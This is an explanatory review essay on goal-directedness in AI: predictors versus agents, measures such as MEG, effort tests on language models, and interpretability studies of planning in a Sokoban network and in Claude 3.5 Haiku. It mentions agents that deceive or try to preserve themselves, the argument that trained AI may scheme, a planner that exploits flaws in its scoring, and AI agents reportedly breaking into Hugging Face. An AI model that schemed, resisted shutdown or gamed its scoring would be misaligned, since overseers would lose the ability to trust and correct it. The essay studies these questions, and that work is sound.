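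The reasoning is sound for an ideal predictor, but real models make mistakes, and a small bias towards some outcome might look like an ordinary error. *FAQ* also does not claim that a predictor without goals is safe. It describes a machine with a switch that selects either a system that does nothing or one that tries to do as much harm as possible. The machine has no preferences until someone sets the switch. A language model has far more settings, few of them dangerous, but a person could still search for a dangerous one.

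*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes building on this separation. Leading companies are developing agents that plan, act and pursue goals, and experiments have shown that such agents may deceive people or try to preserve themselves. The paper's alternative, "Scientist AI", is a non-agentic system that would help researchers make scientific progress, including on AI safety, and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents that others build.

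For example, a guardrail might estimate the probability that a robot's next action will injure someone, and separate software might block the action if the estimate exceeds 1%. The predictor would need to know a great deal about robots and people, but people would choose the threshold and decide what counts as an injury. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't rule out this design, because it shows that a capable agent must contain a predictive model, not that a predictor must have goals.

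### Predictions that change what they predict

When agents act on a prediction, accuracy alone may not determine what the prediction should be. Suppose a hundred parcel robots prefer to travel together, and all of them consult a forecast of which route most robots will take. Whether the forecast is "bridge" or "tunnel", they all take that route and the forecast is right. Accuracy therefore gives a predictor no basis for choosing between the two forecasts, even though its choice decides where all the robots go.

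When more than one prediction would come true if made, something in the predictor has to determine which one it makes. This might be an accident of training, with no wider pattern. But if the predictor consistently made the predictions that led to one kind of outcome, an observer could attribute a goal to it, and accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the pattern. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* mentions self-fulfilling prophecies but excludes them by assumption, so its argument doesn't show that a real predictor would avoid them.

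When a model learns from old records, its predictions cannot affect the events it is predicting, so training gives it no reward for influencing them. That changes if developers score predictions against events that the predictions helped to cause, or train the model on text that people wrote in response to its earlier output. One remedy is to ask the model to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This gives the model less influence over the result, but the answer may be less useful to someone who intends to act on it.

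The objection applies to Scientist AI as much as to any other predictor, since researchers would presumably act on its answers. It shows that removing a system's goals doesn't remove its influence on the world, and that the designer still needs a rule for choosing among predictions that would each come true if made. It doesn't show that such a system must have goals.

### Predictors inside a loop that acts

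A short program can turn a good predictor into part of an agent. Suppose the program uses the predictor to estimate the probability of delivery by each route, sends the robot along the route with the highest probability, and repeats this after every step. The goal is then in one line of code, and a programmer could reverse it by changing "highest" to "lowest".

The same world model can serve many different goals, so a better predictor leaves less work for anyone building an agent around it. The whole system can have goals even if its predictor has none.

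*Using predictors in corrigible systems* treats this arrangement as an advantage. If the outer program is ordinary software, people can inspect it, restrict how it uses the predictor's answers, and shut it down. The program also need not search for the action with the highest score. These features make the goal easier to control, which is a good reason to prefer a goal in readable code to one hidden in a network. But the combined system still needs a goal to choose a route.

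A language model that writes a long text already runs in a loop, because each piece of output becomes part of the input for the next prediction. A character it depicts can therefore pursue a goal for many steps, though *Using predictors in corrigible systems* notes that the character may drift. When other software carries out the commands in the text, it matters little in practice to the people affected that the goal belongs to a character. *FAQ* argues that the source of a behaviour still matters, because two systems that play chess equally well may behave very differently elsewhere. That is a good reason to study the predictor separately, but we also need to know the character's goal to predict what the running system will do next.

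### Why current frontier models are not clean cases

Developers first train frontier language models to predict text, then train them further with reinforcement learning. Some of this further training closely resembles the tunnel log. Russo reports that many developers now sample a model's answers, keep those that score well, and train the model to imitate them. Generating text doesn't involve the kind of luck found in the gambling game, because each chosen word is added to the text. But such luck can arise when the model uses tools whose results it does not control.

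After enough rounds, a model trained in this way no longer predicts what people would typically write. In Brun and Sun's idealised setting, it converges on the highest-scoring behaviour among the options it started with. Other reinforcement methods push models towards high scores more directly. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which further training made the model's probabilities less accurate on a test of general knowledge. We therefore can't apply the argument about ideal predictors to a model after such training, although the post acknowledges that this doesn't prove GPT-4 acquired goals.

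Frontier models also do not clearly meet the assumptions of the theorem about goal-directed agents. They work in a changing world that they observe only in part, some of their actions are irreversible, and nobody has established a limit on their failure rate for every task up to a given depth. The experiment with 20 states suggests that a model of the environment may be recoverable even from an agent that violates the assumptions, but the real world has far more states. A language model that reliably completes long and varied tasks very probably encodes a lot of predictive knowledge. It may also represent goals, depending on its training, but establishing this requires evidence from its behaviour and from inside the network.

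## Does attributing a goal to a system help predict what it will do?

Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to test for goals without looking inside a system. The observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out what such an agent would do, and checks whether the system does it. On this view, a goal is real enough if attributing it predicts behaviour that simpler descriptions don't predict.

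*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain this, so the goal adds nothing. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The computer example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A description of the network's mechanism would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

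The last example is a difficulty for Leventov's view. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, by choosing a move directly from the board position. It then has no plan in the sense used here, but describing it by a goal still predicts its moves well.

### A contest between agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to choose between two descriptions of a system. It is either a "device", which simply maps inputs to outputs, or an "agent", which acts to maximise a utility function. The observer gives each hypothesis a starting probability of one half, then updates these probabilities based on how probable the system's movements are under each hypothesis.

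Their test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move according to what is in front of it and which move it made last. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, but makes mistakes on some fraction of its moves. The observer doesn't know which device or agent the triangle might be, and so averages over all the possibilities. These are the resulting surprises, −ln p, for several paths:

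| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The hypothesis with the lower surprise is more probable. For the direct route to a balloon, the difference in surprise of 6.85 makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The observer also attributes the slow route to an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there. Neither hypothesis explains random movement well, but the observer gives a device a probability of 0.92.

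Another path is directly relevant to Leventov's claim that agents may drop their goals at any step. The triangle heads towards one balloon, then turns and goes to another. If the observer assumes that an agent never changes its goal, the path has a surprise of 92.14 for an agent and 64.49 for a device, so the triangle counts as a device. If the observer allows for occasional changes, the surprise for an agent falls to 30.30, below the figure for a device.

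However, each change of goal adds to the surprise. With four possible goals, a change at step 20 adds about ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4, while treating a single move as a random pick from four directions adds only ln 4, or 1.4. An agent that changed its goal at every step would therefore be harder to predict from its goals than by guessing.

This favours describing the parcel robot by its destination. If its goal is the house rather than the bridge, an observer who knows about the barrier doesn't have to assume that its goal has changed when it turns towards the tunnel.

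The outcome also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. If any computer program counted as a device, one program could simulate every agent, so describing an agent as a device would never add more than a fixed amount to the length of the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest limiting this by also considering a program's running time. They accept that the final probability is subjective. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

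### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices.

The observer first picks a utility function that the system might be serving. Agents can serve it more or less competently, so for each level of success the observer takes the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does. The observer then finds which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, and compares its predictions with uniform guessing. For one choice among n actions, the score is

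MEG = max over β of E[ln p_β(a | s)] − ln(1/n)

Here p_β(a | s) is the probability the softmax rule predicts for action a in situation s, using weights of e^(β × expected utility). E is the average over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes. The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and always sees which side the cheese is on. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and the score is

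0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that goes towards the cheese half the time scores 0, and one that always does scores 0.69 nats. The scores for separate choices add up, so a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores about 1.93 nats over ten choices. Its choices are then typically about seven times as probable under the hypothesis that the cheese is its goal as under a 50/50 guess.

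The parcel robot's score for delivery is below 0.03 at γ = 1, because it picks the bridge only slightly more often than the tunnel. At γ = 10 the score is 0.64. The robot's preferences and predictions are the same in both cases, so the score measures how clearly the robot's behaviour shows the goal and is a poor guide to whether the robot has that goal.

The robot scores 0.08 for delivery when its preferences are reversed and γ = 1, which is higher than its score when it preferred to deliver. This is because a system that reliably avoids an outcome is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give a system that avoids the outcome a negative score.

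MEG also can't distinguish some subgoals from final goals. If a system's choices can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate states, MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards those states as towards the outcome. As they put it, an agent with a goal for next week must also have one for tomorrow. This makes goals easier to detect, since the observer doesn't have to wait until next week. But it means a high score for crossing the river doesn't show whether the crossing is the robot's final goal or a step towards another.

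The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Like the lookup table, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only goals about the state of the world, not about the system's own actions. For the same reason, they think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

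Calculating a system's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) requires running different policies in the environment, because the observer has to know which actions serve the goal. A goal predicts behaviour only when combined with a model of what actions lead to. Even then, MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters, and a goal that fits its behaviour there may not predict what it does elsewhere, as in goal misgeneralisation.

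### When knowing the goal is not enough

Suppose one parcel robot has the goal of delivering its parcels and always picks the best plan for doing so. A second robot has the goal of losing its parcels, but its planner has a fault and always picks the worst plan for that goal. Both take the bridge every time, so an observer can't tell a system's goals from flaws in its planning by behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) addresses this problem.

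Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the second robot differs from the first by only one reversal in its preferences and one in its planner, which adds very little to the description. The measures above give definite answers because they are built on an assumption about how an agent plans. Orseau and colleagues assume that it takes the best action apart from random mistakes, and MacDermott and colleagues assume that it follows the softmax rule.

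An observer can predict the next trip without knowing how the two robots differ, but an engineer who repairs the second robot's planner needs to know, because that robot will then start losing parcels.

Knowing the goal may not be enough to predict what a system will do either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI that chooses whatever its world model predicts will have the highest utility. The observer can see each outcome's utility, and the AI's model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. But many models meet that condition, and the observer doesn't know which one the AI has.

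In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1, and 40% of patients are at level 1. All of the patients at level 1 do well on B, and half of them do well on A. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug, which holds blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the AI choose now?

The patients whom the drug brings to level 1 may respond differently from those who were there already, so B may not be the right answer, even though it seems obvious. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that both fit everything the observer has seen. In the first, B would work for 80% of all patients at level 1 and A for 20%, so an AI with this model chooses B. In the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so the AI chooses A. The observer therefore can't predict whether the AI will choose A or B, even knowing exactly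 what it is trying to achieve.

Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule a choice out. Suppose a fraction p of patients are naturally at level 1, with the same success rates as before. In the worst case for B, every other patient would do well on A and badly on B. B's advantage is then

p − (0.5p + 1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

At p = 0.4, this is −0.4, so the observer can't rule out A. When p is above two-thirds, B is better in every possible model, so the observer can be certain that the AI will choose it. The AI's choice in a new situation is therefore easier to predict if similar cases were common before. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out either treatment.

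Richens and colleagues' theorem about recovering world models would not fill this gap. It shows how to recover an agent's predictions for the environment in which the agent is competent, and Bellot and colleagues already grant the observer knowledge of those predictions.

This is good evidence for Leventov's emphasis on predictions, since the missing information was all about the AI's world model. But Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue a substitute for the utility the observer sees. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the AI's behaviour is no basis for predicting its choice in a new situation. If they are closely correlated, the observer can again set limits, though wider ones. We therefore need to know something about both a system's goals and its predictions to predict what it will do in a new situation.

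### Ability and effort in language models

A system that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying very hard. MEG does not distinguish between these, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that does. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

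GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well. A score of 0 means it does no better than random, and a negative score means it does worse.

The parcel robot can work out that the bridge is the better route. It would deliver with probability 0.8 if it used that ability fully, and with probability 0.65 if it picked routes at random. At γ = 1, its actual probability is 0.684, which gives a score of 0.23. At γ = 10, the score is 0.98. With reversed preferences and γ = 1, the score is −0.40, and the negative value means that the robot is working against delivery.

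For a language model, the hard part is finding out what it could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that they could split into parts, tested each part separately, and calculated how well the model would do if it performed every part equally well in the full task. All the tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high:

- In *information gathering*, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%.
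- In *cognitive effort*, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks between two towers so that the lower one was as high as possible.
- *Plan and execute* was the same, except that the model also had to build the towers. There was a 20% chance that an action would be replaced by a random one, and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear.
- The *combined* task added the noisy measurements to plan and execute.

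To score information gathering, for example, they first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that made errors of the same size in the full task and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The height of the simulated tower shows what the model could have achieved.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that required measuring the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then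 built poor towers without doing so.

A model's skill often didn't match its effort. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers they were told to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the models themselves. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well below what it could have achieved.

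Longer conversations might also have made the models less accurate. To check this, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the parts of the task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain the lower accuracy.

An observer who knew only a model's goal and its abilities would therefore have predicted better towers than most models built. The models may also have been balancing the task against other aims from their training, such as keeping answers short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and compare it to how people weigh a task against saving energy. If so, the models may have seemed to lack effort because they were pursuing a slightly different goal from the stated one.

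In a later test, the goal a model was given did not predict everything it did. Arghal and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a whole grid and told it to reach the goal square. The model performed about equally well when they rotated or reflected the grid, as expected if it was aiming for the square. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

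In another grid, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key. Assuming that the model is trying to reach the goal square lets us predict most of what it does, but not its attraction to keys. An accurate description of the grid and its routes wouldn't predict that attraction either.

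### Do long tasks require wanting?

Nate Soares claimed in 2023 that an AI's ability to solve long tasks goes together with "wanting" things in a behavioural sense, meaning that it keeps steering towards them when obstacles appear, whatever is happening inside it. Long tasks involve setbacks that nobody can list in advance, so a system that gives up at the first one is unlikely to finish. Someone who replied to Soares disagreed and predicted that systems would manage longer tasks without such wants.

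Everitt and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of persistence. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, made it collapse partway through, and let them choose whether to stop or start again. In one run, a version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, saying that the wind made the job impractical. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11 blocks, started again and finished all 15. Except for the Gemini models, the models' persistence on this task broadly matched their goal-directedness on the other tasks.

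AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023, and they couldn't do so if they stopped at every setback. If wanting means only such persistence, Soares was right, but his claim is then almost true by definition. His critics could reply that the agents persist with whatever task the user sets, so a different instruction would give them a different "want". The tests by Everitt and colleagues and by Arghal and colleagues can't show whether an agent also develops lasting wants of its own, because both measure only how well models pursue a goal given in the prompt.

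The weaker claim is still useful for Leventov's question, because the outcome an agent is working towards remains a good predictor of its behaviour after a setback makes it replan.

### Does the measure have to be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples involve outcomes a system can't affect. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. The same applies to a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, and to a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

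MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero when a system's choices can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards cheese. They are right, but this matters little if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. A mouse's behaviour in a grid without cheese gives no evidence about whether it likes cheese, so testing that requires a grid with cheese in it.

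Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the method of Everitt and colleagues could help with such cases, because it compares what an agent does with the best it could do. For the stone, the best result and the random result are the same, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which seems right.

Their objection about granularity, that past behaviour may also fit a slightly more specific goal, is more serious. MacDermott and colleagues encountered this problem in an experiment where an agent received a reward for reaching any of several neighbouring squares. As they added more squares, the agent's score for the actual reward fell, because reaching one of them became easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it always went to the nearest squares, as it would if its goal were to reach only those.

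Observers can disagree in the same way about real systems. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators disagreed about what the agents' goal was.

If a measure can be relative to a stated goal, "any of these squares" and "the nearest square" get separate scores. We can then look for a situation where the two goals lead to different predictions, such as one where the nearest square is blocked. Such experiments could answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse.

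No finite series of experiments will exclude every possible refinement of a goal description, so we can't establish *the* goal of a system. But we can often find one that predicts well enough for the situations we care about. A parcel company may need to know whether its robot will still deliver after dark, and can test that without deciding between all the other descriptions of the robot's goal.

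A measure also has to be relative to a model of the system and its surroundings. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) both assume this. They study "as-if" agency, in which treating a system as an agent is optional and there are usually many ways to do it. According to the first, the conditions for interpreting a system as if it consistently updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule are fairly weak, and even a thermostat is worth studying in this way. The second questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. Being able to describe a system as an agent is therefore weak evidence about it. We learn more by comparing the agent description with others, such as a device description, because another description may fit better.

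The strongest remaining problem is how to account for other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that want the same piece of cheese, know that they are competing, and can watch each other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, which depends in turn on what the other expects the first to do. MEG assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't reason about it. Game theory offers ways to calculate the best strategies, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

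We could make the calculation manageable by holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment. The other mouse's score would then depend on that particular rival, and might be quite different against a better bluffer. This limits what we can learn from the existing tests about AI agents that work alongside people and other AI agents. The models that Everitt and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues tested worked alone, with nobody competing for the blocks or the goal square.

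## Are there goals or plans inside trained networks?

Behavioural tests can show that a goal predicts what a system does, but not whether anything inside the system corresponds to that goal. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns many heuristics that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a name people may give to the resulting pattern of behaviour. They contrast this with *goal realism*, the view that a trained network holds a goal and its behaviour follows from that goal.

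Reductionists agree with Leventov that goals are secondary, but they treat heuristics as primary, while he treats predictions and plans as primary. A network could have either goals or plans without the other, so we need separate evidence for each.

### Does a network have a slot for its goal?

Belrose and Pope were replying to an argument that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme, meaning that they behave well only in order to pursue other ends later. The argument starts from the premise that many more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave honestly. This makes scheming likely only if training picks a goal more or less at random and the rest of the network then serves whichever goal it picked. (Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as a fallback, aimed at people who still accept some reasoning of this kind.)

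One of their objections is that keeping the goal separate from everything else is inefficient. A network that could pursue any goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its present one, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for its own task. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for one task than by assembling it from reusable modules. This is a good reason to doubt that a network trained on a single game stores its goal separately. The objection is weaker for AI agents trained to follow all kinds of instructions, because they constantly have to switch goals.

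Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner goal might tell us little about behaviour. They imagine a hospital whose planning system uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. With a moderate number of plans, the choice depends heavily on which plans the language model tends to generate. With a huge number, the system finds plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Either way, it doesn't look for creative ways to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the administrators into cancelling all surgery.

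The example shows that a score inside a system can be a misleading summary of what the system does, but the score is still one of the causes of its behaviour. If the hospital's system picked the plan with the highest score, patients would get very different operations, just as the parcel robot's choices changed when we reversed its preferences. Someone predicting the system's behaviour needs to know both the score and the plans the language model is likely to propose.

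Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a position between the two views. An agent with "clean" goal-directedness has a goal that is separate from the machinery that pursues it, including its world model and reasoning. An agent with "messy" goal-directedness runs on a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, so its final goals are hard to separate from its subgoals, beliefs and skills. Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but may also grab a cookie when passing the jar without having decided to.

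How much an agent reasons explicitly about how to reach a goal, rather than relying on heuristics, plausibly depends on its training. Varied environments favour explicit reasoning, while pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours heuristics. Carlsmith gives the example of a bond trader with well-trained instincts, who will often do better than a colleague who reasons through every trade, but whose instincts would lead to bad trades in cryptocurrency.

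In a messy agent, changing the goal may also change how well it performs. Carlsmith compares two equally able workers on a factory farm. One loves animals and took the job to raise money for animal welfare, and the other enjoys the work. The first will probably do the job less well, because compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals. Carlsmith doesn't think messiness makes AI systems safe, since people are messy too and can still seek power.

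### Reading a quantity and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers it computes from its current input. Its weights, which are learned during training, determine how it computes them. Researchers mostly look for plans and goals in the activations, using two methods.

*Probing* tests whether a network's activations contain enough information to work out some quantity. A researcher trains a simple model, the probe, to predict the quantity from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the parcel robot has two activations, with values 1 and 3, and a probe for "will take the bridge" gives them weights of 1 and −1. The score is 1 − 3 = −2, and because it is negative, the probe predicts the tunnel.

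A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The robot's activations might reveal how cloudy the sky is, because its camera sees the sky, even if clouds never affect its route. *Intervention* tests for use. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then checks whether the network's behaviour changes to match. If h is the list of activations, p the probe's weights and α the score the researcher wants, the smallest change that reaches α is

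h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

To raise the robot's score from −2 to 2, we would add 2 to the first activation and subtract 2 from the second. If the robot then turns towards the bridge, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, the robot probably uses what the probe found.

### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid and onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network called DRC that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its designers didn't give it an explicit world model or a planning procedure. It has three layers of memory laid out like the board, each with 32 numbers per square, and it updates them three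 times before every move.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. For many squares, the agent would never do either. Linear probes that read only the 32 numbers in the network's memory for a single square predicted these facts far better than probes that read the board.

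Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network built several paths at a time, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path was blocked, the network could replace it with a longer one, and sometimes reassigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the plan they decoded became more accurate over the 15 extra updates this gave the network.

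To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates over 200 levels of each type:

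| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results varied widely among random probes, but their averages were well below those for trained probes in every layer. This is strong evidence that the network has plans and acts on them. The agent still put every box on a target, but by a worse route, which shows that changing a plan can leave the goal intact.

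Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a network of the same kind on harder levels. Their probe predicted the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's behaviour accordingly 49.3% of the time. Edits that would have trapped a box tended to fail. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

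When the researchers forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. We would expect this of an agent that keeps its goal when its plan changes, like the parcel robot when it turns from the bridge to the tunnel. The network also often walked in circles before making an irreversible move, apparently because it had learned to give itself time to think. Its plans changed 60% faster while it circled.

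### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later examined the network in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each of which holds one number for every square. They found that 59 of these channels store planned movements. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square. Of the other 37 channels, eight represent positions, mostly those of targets but also some of boxes and the agent.

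The researchers erased the information each group of channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still cut it by 41.3%.

The comparison mostly shows which information the network needs to store, not whether the plan matters more than the targets. The method removes only what is in the network's memory. The targets are visible at every step, so the network can recover them immediately, but a half-finished plan isn't visible on the board and has to be kept in memory.

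The network starts a plan by detecting boxes and targets and activating the plan channels next to them. Its weights then extend the plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights encode how each action changes a position, so the network has learned part of a world model without being given one. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both paths remained active.

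This mechanism counts against Leventov's claim if the claim means that goals derive from plans. In the Sokoban network, the order is partly the reverse, because plans start from the targets. A target serves as a goal because of learned connections from target squares to the plan channels, which stay the same when the plan changes. These connections are spread through a network that also does everything else, whereas PlaNet's reward model is a separate component.

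Some of the network's apparent goals are not represented inside it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan channels don't encode the length of a path, even though the training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step and the agent tends to take short routes. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target before a longer one is complete. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The agent therefore behaves as if it had the goal of finishing quickly without representing that goal, as reductionists would predict.

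The network also tends to avoid turns, because the connections that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that bend it. It breaks some ties between equally good paths by favouring one direction over another. These heuristics affect which plan it chooses, so "put the boxes on the targets" doesn't fully describe the network, even though it was trained only to do that. Carlsmith's notion of messy goal-directedness seems to fit it well.

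Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a learned goal by reasoning internally. They say it settles whether such agents exist. However, the 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network does not search by generating several plans, scoring them and picking the best, because it looked for a score for each plan and found none. The 2025 study argues that the strength of the activations in the plan channels partly serves as such a score. The evidence that the network plans is very good, but whether it optimises a goal depends on how strictly we define a score.

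There is some evidence that these findings extend beyond one network. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it remains unknown whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban suits their methods unusually well because its rules are local and the network's memory has the same shape as the board.

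### Choosing the rhyme first

A rhyming poem gives researchers something to compare a language model's memory with, much as a board does in a game, because the rhyme scheme limits how each line can end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They translated the model's activations into features that people can interpret more easily, then traced how these features affected each other.

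In one test, the model had to continue a poem whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's activity already represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, as IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* also reports, and it then wrote a line ending in that word. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model picks out possible rhymes in advance and that these shape the whole line. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that it would write word by word without much forethought.

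When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

Without "rabbit", the model found another rhyme, so the requirement to rhyme outlasted the word chosen to meet it. With "green" in place, however, the model worked towards that word even though it didn't rhyme. The chosen word was therefore guiding the line by itself, like the predicted states that the robot arm's upper planner passed to its lower planner. The model dropped "rabbit" so easily that Leventov could reasonably call it a prediction, but while it was in place, it also functioned as a goal for the words before it.

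This study covered a single model and gave detailed explanations of individual examples, not success rates over hundreds of cases. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as qualitative and proposes much simpler tests that researchers could use more widely. It applies them to rhymes and to question answering, where a model may also have to prepare for a word before reaching it. For example, a model should write "an" if it is going to answer "elephant" and "a" if it is going to answer "whale".

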